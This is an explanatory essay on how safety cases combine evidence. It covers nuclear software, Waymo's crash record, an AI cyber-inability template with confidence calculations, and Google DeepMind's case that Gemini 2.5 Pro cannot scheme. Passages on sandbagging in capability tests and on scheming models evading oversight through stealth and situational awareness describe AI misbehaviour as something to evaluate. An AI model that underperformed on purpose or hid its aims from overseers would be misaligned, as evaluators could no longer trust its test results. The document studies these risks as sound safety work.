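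Cost used to be another obstacle, since three versions take about three times as much work as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again, now that language models write programs cheaply. The lower cost also makes larger experiments on joint failures possible.

### Two lines of argument for Sizewell B

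Safety engineers use the same idea when they support one claim about a system's safety with two lines of argument, often called legs, in the hope that a flaw in one won't affect the other. The safety case for Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, used two legs to support a claim about the probability that the software in the reactor's primary protection system would fail when needed.

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes the two lines. One rested on the quality of the developers' design process, and the other on direct examination of the finished system through testing and static analysis (studying the code without running it). A British defence standard instead suggested combining statistical testing with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification.

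To see why anyone would want a second line, consider the testing line on its own. If the software handles 4,603 random demands without failing, an expert can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. This assumes that the test demands are representative of real ones. Suppose the expert is only 99% sure of that, and treats the claim as false if the assumption is wrong. The total doubt is then

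$$0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \approx 0.02$$

or twice the original 1%. Further failure-free tests shrink the first term but can't touch the second, so the doubt never falls below 1% however long the testing goes on.

A second line of evidence that relies on different assumptions can overcome this limit. Two lines that each give 90% confidence would together give 99% if their doubts were independent. Bloomfield and Littlewood thought such independence unlikely. For instance, a single test failure would refute a claim from the other line that the program is perfect. They also mentioned research showing that physicists overestimated the accuracy of their measurements of constants such as the speed of light for more than a century, even though separate groups around the world made the measurements.

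### When favourable evidence lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a probability model of a safety case that combines evidence from testing and proof. The testing relies on an oracle, which is whatever decides if each output is correct, and the proof relies on the specification. If the engineers have misunderstood what the software should do, both may be wrong, so doubt about one should raise doubt about the other.

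For many sets of beliefs, the second line of evidence reduces the expert's doubt about the claim. In one example, either line alone leaves 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4%, which is too low by a factor of about three.

In another example, the expert begins 80% confident that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. A successful proof alone raises this confidence to 96.6%, and passing 10,006 tests without a failure alone raises it to 99.96%. With both, it is 96.7%. So an expert who already has the test results becomes less confident on learning that the proof also succeeded.

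The result is easier to follow as a count. Imagine 100,000 systems that match the expert's initial beliefs exactly. The probabilities that Littlewood and Wright report translate into roughly these numbers:

| Evidence | Systems that pass | Too unreliable among them | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 20,000 | 80.0% |
| Proof only | 884 | 30 | 96.6% |
| Tests only | 78,200 | 29 | 99.96% |
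| Tests and proof | 882 | 29 | 96.7% |

The tests remove nearly all of the 20,000 unreliable systems. About 29 pass because their specification and oracle are both wrong, and in the model a wrong oracle approves every output.

The proof then rejects more than 77,000 systems that are reliable enough for the claim but not perfect. This is because, when the specification is correct, almost all the programs that pass are ones that never fail, and the expert believes that only about 1% of programs are that good.

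None of the 29 bad systems drop out, because their specifications are wrong and the model assumes that any program passes a proof against a wrong specification. The 29 were among 78,200 systems and are now among 882.

The same reasoning applies to the expert who has just one system. A proof would rarely succeed if the specification were correct but would certainly succeed if it were wrong, so a successful proof makes the expert suspect the specification. A wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, in which case the clean test record is weak evidence that the system is correct. The successful proof raises the expert's probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04%, after the tests alone, to 3.7%.

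Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs, and they admit that some of the numbers look unrealistic. The assumption that a wrong specification lets everything through is deliberately pessimistic. A real developer would probably also correct the program until the proof succeeded, which would make success less surprising. Littlewood and Wright searched for the opposite case, in which adding helpful test results to a helpful proof lowers confidence, and didn't find one.

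The same paper has a simpler example that seems more likely to come up in practice. An expert starts out 99.6% confident in a system, which then passes 17,921 tests without failing. The expert's confidence falls to 66.8%. Given the expert's initial beliefs, even a system with a correct specification should have failed about seven of those tests. The lack of failures therefore suggests that the oracle is broken, and the expert's doubt about the oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%.

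Developers can reduce this problem when they choose the second line of evidence. If testers check the outputs against the original engineering requirements, they can find a mistake in the formal specification that the proof, and any tests that use the specification as the oracle, would miss. The benefit still depends on numbers that an expert may not be able to supply, which is one reason why Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, looked for cautious bounds that need fewer of them.

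*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that several diverse sub-arguments might also raise confidence in claims about AI. Separate AI evaluations can overlap in the same way, so a developer who wants to count two of them as separate support should first ask what mistake would let an unsafe model pass both.

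## Waymo's driverless cars: a combined safety claim later checked against road data

Waymo runs driverless taxis. Before it releases a new version of its software, it has to predict how safely the cars will drive, using simulations, track tests, supervised driving and engineering analysis. Its cars have had well over a hundred crashes with injuries, so for the common kinds of crash we can compare the company's safety claim with what happened. US reactors, by contrast, have had one core melt in fifty years, which is too few to check the 1975 forecast closely.

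### How many miles it would take

The obvious way to show that a car is safe is to drive it and count the deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles a test fleet would have to drive to show this. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for ordinary US traffic and a confidence level of 95%.

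Suppose the driverless cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers. The chance of a death in any one mile is then $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, and the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

To claim with 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than people, the fleet needs a clean record so long that cars this dangerous would achieve it only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

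$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{p} \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. In 2016 the most any developer had logged was about 1.3 million miles, according to Paddock, quoted in Fortune (2016). Human drivers would drive that far without a death 98.6% of the time, so a record of that length with no deaths is almost no evidence of safety.

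Driverless Future, a website, argued that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, which gives a requirement of 291 million test miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects to the larger figures from RAND and companies in the car industry, such as RAND's 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement, because they rely on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Even if both objections are right, test driving is still impractical as the only proof of safety before release.

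The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same for all 275 million miles. A developer that keeps changing its software has to argue that miles driven by the old version still count as evidence for the new one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence, so developers had to combine it with other evidence.

### The evidence behind a release

Waymo staff have described the company's method in two papers. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains how Waymo structures its safety case. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists twelve criteria for approving a release. The top-level claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from industry standards that accepts some risk as long as society would find it tolerable.

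The safety case covers three kinds of hazard: architectural, such as a badly placed sensor that leaves a blind spot; behavioural, such as driving too close to other road users; and operational, such as a malicious stranger getting into the car. The 2023 paper states the assumptions behind this scheme, including that Waymo can identify a sufficiently exhaustive list of hazards. Passing tests on the listed hazards doesn't establish this side-claim.

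For the hazard analysis, engineers look for malfunctions, design shortcomings and foreseeable misuse. They estimate how likely each cause is and the worst harm it could plausibly do, then prioritise fixes for those above a risk target. Waymo also tests its cars on closed courses and on public roads with a specialist on board.

Another set of tests puts the software into conflicts that other road users start, such as a car pulling out in front of it. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo compares the outcome with that of a reference driver, a model of a person who is unimpaired and has their eyes on the conflict. The comparison is demanding in one respect, since real drivers are sometimes drunk or looking at their phones. Testers compare whether each driver crashes and how likely an injury is, then score groups of scenarios, so the software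 can do worse than the reference driver in one scenario and make up for it in another.

The criterion for predicted collision risk comes closest to a combined forecast. Waymo takes collisions and near misses from testing and earlier operations, simulates how events could have gone differently, and estimates collisions per million miles at each level of severity. It then compares these rates with a human benchmark. The other criteria cover matters such as traffic rules, pedestrians, cybersecurity and cars that stop where they shouldn't.

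Several of the criteria rely on simulation, so a single flaw in the simulation could cause errors in more than one of them. For example, if simulated drivers brake sooner than real ones, the predicted crash rate and the scores in simulated conflicts could both look too good.

### Who makes the decision

Waymo sets a target for each criterion in advance, and people then weigh the twelve results together without a formula. Favarò and colleagues call this "qualitative aggregation" and write that nobody can currently add up such different risks into a fully numerical total. No criterion formally outranks the others, and a single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked entire deployments.

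Each method's owner writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the company's Safety Board makes the decision. The Board can also attach conditions, such as excluding dense fog, starting with part of the fleet, capping the total mileage or allowing more miles in one city than another. These limits reduce the harm if the prediction is wrong, though they don't make it more accurate.

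A separate team writes the safety case and another reviewer checks it for bias, but they all work for Waymo. The published criteria don't include the targets, and the 2023 paper describes methods without giving results. An outsider therefore can't tell how close a release came to failing, or how the Board would weigh one bad result against eleven good ones. Relying on the Board's judgement is reasonable when there is no agreed formula for the decision, but readers have to trust people they can't question.

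### Crashes per million miles

The road data are much more open. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the company's figures of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, these rates imply about 182 injury crashes instead of 1,023, or 82% fewer. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%, allowing only for chance in Waymo's own count.

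Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 55. This implies that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The interval is wider because there were so few events, roughly 85% to 99%.

Waymo produced these numbers itself, using a method its researchers had published in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. The reduction has hardly changed as the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold.

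Waymo also breaks down the injury crashes by type on its safety website. These figures cover 220.6 million miles, to the end of March 2026:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 139 | 73 | −48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | −97% |
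| Between vehicles moving sideways | 57 | 11 | −81% |
| Involving a cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84% |
| Following an earlier crash | 46 | 19 | −59% |
| Involving a motorcycle | 38 | 6 | −84% |

The gain is smallest for rear-end collisions, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car has less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the vehicle in front. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body supported by US car insurers, found this pattern in its own study. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often.

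Head-on crashes are an exception to the overall pattern. Waymo's cars had eight that set off an airbag, compared with an expected eleven, but the difference is not statistically significant.

All these rates depend on the mileage that Waymo reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. Its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as the rates, but the method can't show whether the cars crash less often overall.

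### The human side of the comparison

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the company operates. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo's cars use, leaving out freeways. They then adjust the human crash rate in two ways.

One adjustment gives more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most. The effect can be large. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), also from Waymo, reports that after the commercial launch in San Francisco, the cars drove in areas with a crash rate over 30% above the county's average. The other adjustment assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, a national estimate that may not fit each city.

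If 32% of crashes go unreported, correcting for them means dividing the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to 74%. Also removing a 30% location adjustment in every city would leave an advantage of about 66%. The exact percentage is debatable, but these two adjustments don't account for the result. The figure for serious injuries includes no correction for unreported crashes.

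Differences between cities in Waymo's crash reduction depend heavily on the human benchmark. Through March 2026, Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranged only from 0.57 per million miles in Phoenix to 0.93 in Atlanta, while the human benchmark ranged from 2.03 in Phoenix to 7.25 in San Francisco. Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco is therefore due in large part to the high human crash rate there, or to how the researchers estimated that rate.

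IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* is the best outside check. It counts crashes serious enough that a driver would normally report them to the police, and reports 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. With a count of 64, the uncertainty interval for that reduction is very roughly 60% to 75%. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

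In San Francisco, however, IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes, and in Austin it found 4% more, though the Austin sample was small. Waymo's 90% figure covers only crashes with injuries, so the San Francisco figure doesn't contradict it. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. If human drivers in a city report few minor crashes, their record looks better than it is. Nobody has shown that this explains the whole difference.

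### What critics say, and Waymo's answers

Some critics object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their view that the comparison mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. The reinsurer Swiss Re tested this in a study with Waymo that compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance.

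That is a good answer to the point about old cars, though Waymo took part in the study. Liability claims are also a narrower measure than crashes, because they mostly arise when the insured driver may be at fault.

It doesn't answer the point about distraction. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, told reporters that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" than human drivers, "who can be impaired or drowsy" (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). Waymo replies that its benchmark is meant to measure the cars' effect on roads as they are. It would also like to compare the cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles those drivers cover. The tests against the reference driver address that question in staged conflicts, which is weaker evidence than road data would be.

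According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a different criticism, that totals like Waymo's can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo partly agrees. It says in its papers that an average can hide poor behaviour in a particular situation, and its release criteria include separate targets for cars that block traffic. The public can see the crash totals but not the results on those targets.

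Harkey also thinks the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Operators must report crashes to the government, but not how many miles they drive. Scanlon and colleagues knew of no company other than Waymo that had published both crash and mileage data for its driverless fleet, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for its competitors.

### Deaths, new cities and new software

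Waymo's cars have now driven almost 275 million miles, the distance in the RAND calculation, but this doesn't show whether they cause fewer deaths, because the calculation required a record with no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in the Phoenix area ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the company's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault.

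At the 2024 US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, average traffic would produce about 3.3 deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo had only one death, a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 16% chance of one or none. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it's a poor match for city streets. Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes on their own. The large drop in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it isn't direct evidence of them.

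New cities raise a similar problem. Waymo operates in 15 US cities, according to Clubic, but the published comparison covers five. Waymo's crash rates are similar across those five, which is some evidence that its driving transfers from one city to another. But none of the five gets significant snow, and Waymo plans to open in snowy Toronto in 2028.

The comparison covers only surface streets. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars operate around construction sites, although federal data showed no Waymo crashes in Phoenix related to freeway construction. A good record on city streets had not shown that the cars could handle construction sites on freeways.

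New software is harder to assess because the totals mix many versions and could hide a recent decline in safety. Subtracting the March totals from the June totals gives about 26 injury crashes in the spring of 2026, assuming Waymo didn't revise the earlier data. That is 84% fewer than the roughly 160 expected, so there was no sign of a decline. The next version will still need its own prediction.

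*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says the company checks such predictions by monitoring its cars after a release to see whether they meet the measures used to approve the release. But neither of the later papers gives the predicted crash rates. The road data support the broad claim that these cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets, but they don't show whether the reduction was larger or smaller than Waymo predicted.

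The company could settle this by publishing a predicted rate before each release. At the current rate, the fleet would have about seven injury crashes in ten million miles, which it drives in less than three weeks. Fourteen or more would be a clear warning, since chance would produce that many only about 1% of the time. The same test for serious injuries would take much longer. The fleet has had three such crashes in 271 million miles, so at its present pace it would have to drive for more than three years before the expected number reached seven.

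## The cyber inability template and the confidence it would need

Waymo's cars have driven far enough for outsiders to check a claim about their crashes. No comparable record shows how much an AI model adds to cyberattacks, so a developer has to argue from tests. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out how such an argument could go. They chose cyberattacks because researchers understood the risk fairly well, and an inability argument because it is the simplest kind and developers already relied on it, often without spelling it out.

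The template lays out the steps a developer would have to take to get from a test score to a claim about risk, but it contains no results for any real model.

### From cyber risk to a test score

The template's top-level claim is that deploying the AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Goemans and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable". They thought nobody could reliably check one for frontier AI, and that a number would suggest more rigour than the evidence allowed.

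The claim then splits into one about conventional attacks, which use techniques that defenders already know and see in practice, and one about novel attacks, which would use AI in ways nobody has seen yet. The side-claim that these two kinds cover every attack is true by definition, but as a result the second branch includes every attack nobody has thought of.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. The template's main example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little or no knowledge of security, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the AI system cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. The scale has seven levels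 of attacker, the highest being a state that may spend a billion dollars on one operation.

The developer doesn't have to test every combination. Goemans and colleagues reason that a system which can't help with the easiest attacks probably can't help with harder ones. The developer would need some evidence for this assumption. It is fair for people, who tend to learn easy skills first, but an AI model's abilities may not develop in the same order.

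Testers can't have a model attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. To interpret a model's score, testers need to know how people at each skill level do on the same challenges. Ideally they would run experiments to find out, but volunteers may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers.

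A test can directly support the lowest-level claim, or leaf claim, that the system did not score higher than the apprentice baseline. But this claim also needs a side-claim that the testers drew out everything the model can do. They may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can improve their prompts, give the model tools and train it further on examples of solved tasks. But a hostile state might get more out of the same model by training it on a private collection of software vulnerabilities.

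Goemans and colleagues attach defeaters, or specific reasons for doubt, to many of the steps. For instance, evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the model does badly on, which outside review of the tasks would help prevent. They assume other steps without evidence, including that the template covers every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks and every important reason a test might miss a capability.

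An inability argument no longer holds once the model can do the tasks, and frontier models have since passed the capability levels at which the template's argument was plausible. The branch for novel attacks is less affected, because it doesn't assume that the model is weak.

### Seven days to respond

The claim in that branch is "The AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer offers evidence about its own response. It shows that it monitors how people use the model and what attackers are doing in general, that it has a procedure for revising the safety case, and that it can take the model offline in an emergency. This evidence may show that the developer would limit the harm, but not that there is no risk. Feakins and colleagues complained about this gap between evidence and claim. The response also works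 only while the developer controls the model, because nobody can take every copy offline if people can download it.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce filled in some of the missing argument. In their version, the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and the attack would do no more than a billion dollars of damage over seven days. They support the damage limit with the claim that no earlier novel attack did more than that in the seven days after its detection. They invented these details to illustrate the method and don't claim that the argument is strong.

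The seven-day response period includes a day for detecting the attack, but the seven days in the damage record begin only after detection. The record therefore leaves out any damage an attack caused before it was detected.

Barrett and colleagues then put illustrative numbers on the claim about the seven-day response:

| Claim | Confidence, given the evidence | Confidence in its side-claim |
|---|---|---|
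| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Staff update the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The model goes offline within one more day | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The last side-claim in the table, for example, is that a successful test of the shutdown procedure represents real conditions. A seventh component, at 0.8, is the side-claim that the three steps follow one another without delay. The product rule gives

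$$(0.6 \times 0.8) \times (0.9 \times 0.9) \times (0.8 \times 0.7) \times 0.8 \approx 0.17$$

which the paper rounds to 0.2. The sum of doubts is

$$0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5$$

Since this is more than 1, overall confidence could be as low as 0% without an assumption about how the components depend on each other. It can't be higher than 60%, the confidence in the weakest component.

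Better evidence for the three steps would not be enough to fix this. Even if all three leaf values were 1, the overall confidence would be only about 0.40, the product of the four side-claims.

The calculation is more useful for comparing repairs to the safety case, which Barrett and colleagues consider the best use of the method. They think nobody should trust the absolute values. One defeater is that novel attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks in the past. If the developer answered it and raised the first value from 0.6 to 0.85, the result would rise from 17% to 25%. Another is that managers under pressure might keep the system running despite the emergency procedure. Answering that one and raising its value from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise the result only to 20%.

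The 0.6 looks generous, because a single slow detection would refute the claim that monitoring catches every novel attack within a day.

### Why each part needs 99.3%

Suppose a decision-maker wants 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If the developer has the same confidence $p$ in each of the seven components, how high must $p$ be?

Under the sum of doubts, the seven components share a total allowance of 5%:

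$$7(1-p) = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - \frac{0.05}{7} \approx 0.9929$$

Under the product rule,

$$p^7 = 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.9927$$

Under either method, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each component. The two methods give nearly the same result when there are few components and little doubt about each.

An assessor who gives judgements 99.3% confidence should be wrong about once in 140 of them. Showing with 95% confidence that an assessor is that reliable would take about 420 judgements in a row without a mistake, by the same reasoning as RAND's calculation of test miles. It's hard to see how anyone could build such a record on questions like whether a company will really switch off a profitable product.

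This fragment is also only a small part of a safety case. With 70 components instead of seven, each would need about 99.93% confidence. The developer can divide the allowed doubt unequally among the components, but that doesn't help much here because the doubt about whether the shutdown test was realistic is 30%, six times the allowance for the whole fragment.

In deriving the sum of doubts, the paper mistakenly states that the probability of at least one claim being false equals the sum of the doubts if they are independent. This is true only if the doubts are mutually exclusive, so that no two claims can be false together. With two independent doubts of 5%, the probability is 9.75%, not 10%, because both claims are false 0.25% of the time. If the sum were exact for independent claims, it would also agree with the product rule, but for the fragment the sum of doubts gives zero confidence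 and the product rule gives 17%.

The paper also lists independence among the assumptions behind the lower bound, but the bound doesn't require it. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) correctly describe the bound as applying to correlated claims. They developed Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues were applying. The error doesn't change the 99.3%, but it matters for judging how cautious that figure is.

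The true requirement may be lower, because positive dependence between components makes it more likely that they all succeed. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same people and budget may support the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown, so these three steps may tend to succeed or fail together. If all seven components always succeeded or failed together, 95% confidence in each would be enough. A developer who doesn't know how strong the dependence is has to plan for 99.3% confidence in each.

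The chain is also stricter than the claim it supports. If detection took two days and the revision only four, the first sub-claim would be false, but the model could still be offline within seven days. A developer could avoid this by estimating the total time directly, instead of giving every step its own deadline.

### Fifty forecasters from one model

Most of these probabilities have to come from somebody's judgement. The Delphi method is a common way to collect expert judgement. Experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues had no experts available and no time to recruit any, so they used fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. They gave each copy one of forty roles, such as economist or technology futurist. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell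 below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had varied less between rounds, which may reward failure to update as much as knowledge.

They first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, all dating from after the end of the model's training data. The panel was better calibrated on these questions than the website's human forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

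The result is surprising because the human forecasts could draw on more than six months of later news. Somebody should try to replicate it with more questions. Good calibration also doesn't mean that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of the 100 answers were yes, somebody who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts wouldn't show which answers were more likely to be yes.

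Barrett and colleagues next asked the panel how likely eight of the template's defeaters were to hold. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for the possibility that a scheming model could get around fine-tuning, was 19%. They ran the whole procedure ten times, and the standard deviation of each estimate was between four and seven percentage points.

So someone else with the same model, prompts and settings would probably get similar numbers. That has some value for an outside reviewer, who can't rerun a private discussion between human experts, but it isn't evidence that the numbers are right. All fifty copies had the same training and share whatever errors came with it, so their agreement is closer to one expert answering fifty times than to fifty experts agreeing. Even Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, which were written by different people, failed together far more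 often than if their failures had been independent.

The Metaculus test doesn't settle the matter either, because its questions had definite answers by a set date, whereas there is no agreed way to decide whether a defeater such as "aggregated scores miss real capabilities", one of the eight, turned out to be true. The panel also gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters did, which may partly explain why seven different objections got nearly the same score. This tendency makes the panel a poor source for a figure like 99.3%, and 100 questions are too few to check such a figure.

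The copies' disagreements may be more informative. The panel tended to be wrong more often on questions where the copies disagreed more, although the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.053$). Barrett and colleagues expect that, for now, developers will use human experts, perhaps with help from language models.

### The risk of an unknown attack

Some doubts will remain however the developer estimates them. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer has to assess the risk of each remaining doubt and explicitly accept it. Suppose the monitoring would eventually find any novel attack, but perhaps not within a day. To assess the risk of late detection, the developer needs to know how likely a novel attack is and how much damage it would do before it is found.

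But the template handles novel attacks separately because nobody can foresee them. The developer relies on monitoring because it can't assess these attacks, but it has to assess them to justify that reliance. Barrett and colleagues expect the same problem with other kinds of harm and other kinds of safety argument.

They suggest putting more weight on resilience but don't develop the idea. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week can cope with many attacks on its computers, whether or not anyone foresaw them. This kind of argument requires less knowledge of the attack but still needs a limit on the damage, and the billion-dollar limit in the fragment depends on past attacks being a good guide to new ones.

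Drills could supply some of the missing evidence. Outside testers could invent an attack, keep it secret from the monitoring staff and time how long the company took to notice it and shut the model down. This would test the seven-day claim end to end, so nobody would need 99.3% confidence in each component. If the drills were independent, 59 successes in a row would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the response works at least 95% of the time.

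Staff might still act differently in a drill than when a shutdown would cost the company money, and an attack that testers can invent may be easier to spot than one they can't. A developer would therefore learn more from drills about the speed of its response than about the attacks it will face.

### Parallel lines and weaker claims

Barrett and colleagues caution that their result holds for a chain of independent claims, and that a different structure might need less confidence in each part. One option is to support each component with two parallel lines of evidence. If the lines are independent, each can carry a doubt of

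$$\sqrt{0.05/7} \approx 0.085$$

so 91.5% confidence in each line would do instead of 99.3%. That is a far more realistic target.

The saving depends almost entirely on independence. If a common cause had a 0.7% chance of defeating both lines, it would use up the component's whole allowance, however good the lines were otherwise. The paper's example for monitoring combines automated analysis of criminals' online chat groups with warnings that companies' security teams share. An attacker who tells nobody and leaves few traces would escape both. If the two sources were independent and each had a 60% chance of being good enough, confidence in detection would rise to 84%, but confidence in the whole fragment would rise only from 17% to 24%.

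Multiplying confidences treats every sub-claim as one more thing that can go wrong, so adding a second line of evidence for the same claim lowers the result. This is one reason Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product rule or the sum of doubts for general use. Their objection has less force for the seven-day fragment, because there the developer must detect the attack, update the safety case and shut the model down.

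The other option is to weaken the top-level claim by putting a probability in it. The developer would argue, for instance, that the chance of cyber misuse causing more than a stated loss is below a stated percentage. Instead of claiming that monitoring catches every novel attack within a day, the developer could claim that it catches at least half of them, and an expert might be much more confident of that. A missed attack would add to the estimated harm instead of refuting the argument.

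To make the weaker claim, the developer would have to estimate how often attacks happen and how much they cost, as quantitative models of cyber risk try to do. These estimates could start from past cases for conventional attacks, but novel attacks have no past cases. The weaker claim would therefore help least with the novel-attack branch, which the seven-day fragment comes from.

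## Google DeepMind's scheming inability case and its outside review

Unlike the cyber template, the inability argument that Google DeepMind published in May 2025 draws on tests of a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It appears in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Mary Phuong and colleagues, and concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini lacked the ability to cause severe harm through scheming, but they didn't try to show that it had no such aims.

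In April 2026, a team of six outsiders published a critique of the case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Stephen Barrett, who led the team, had earlier applied numerical estimates to the cyber template, and Robin Bloomfield helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method the team used. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for presenting its argument and many of its doubts more openly than most developers do, but they found many problems with the argument.

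### The argument and its tests

The top-level claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". As the reviewers set it out, the argument starts from the premise that a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth is the ability to pursue an aim without alerting the people and software overseeing the model. Situational awareness is the model's ability to work out relevant facts about its own setting, such as who is using it and for what, and to act on them. Phuong and colleagues then claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

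Google DeepMind's researchers also specify how much of each ability a model would need. For stealth, they set the threshold at the level of the most skilled humans. They reason that companies' ordinary oversight of staff has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For situational awareness, they set the threshold at "basic", which they never define precisely.

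Google DeepMind tested stealth with five challenges and situational awareness with eleven. Over 50 trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded at eight of the eleven awareness challenges, and its best success rate on the other three was 42%. It did poorly on three of the stealth challenges. On the other two, it succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time, similar to how people did.

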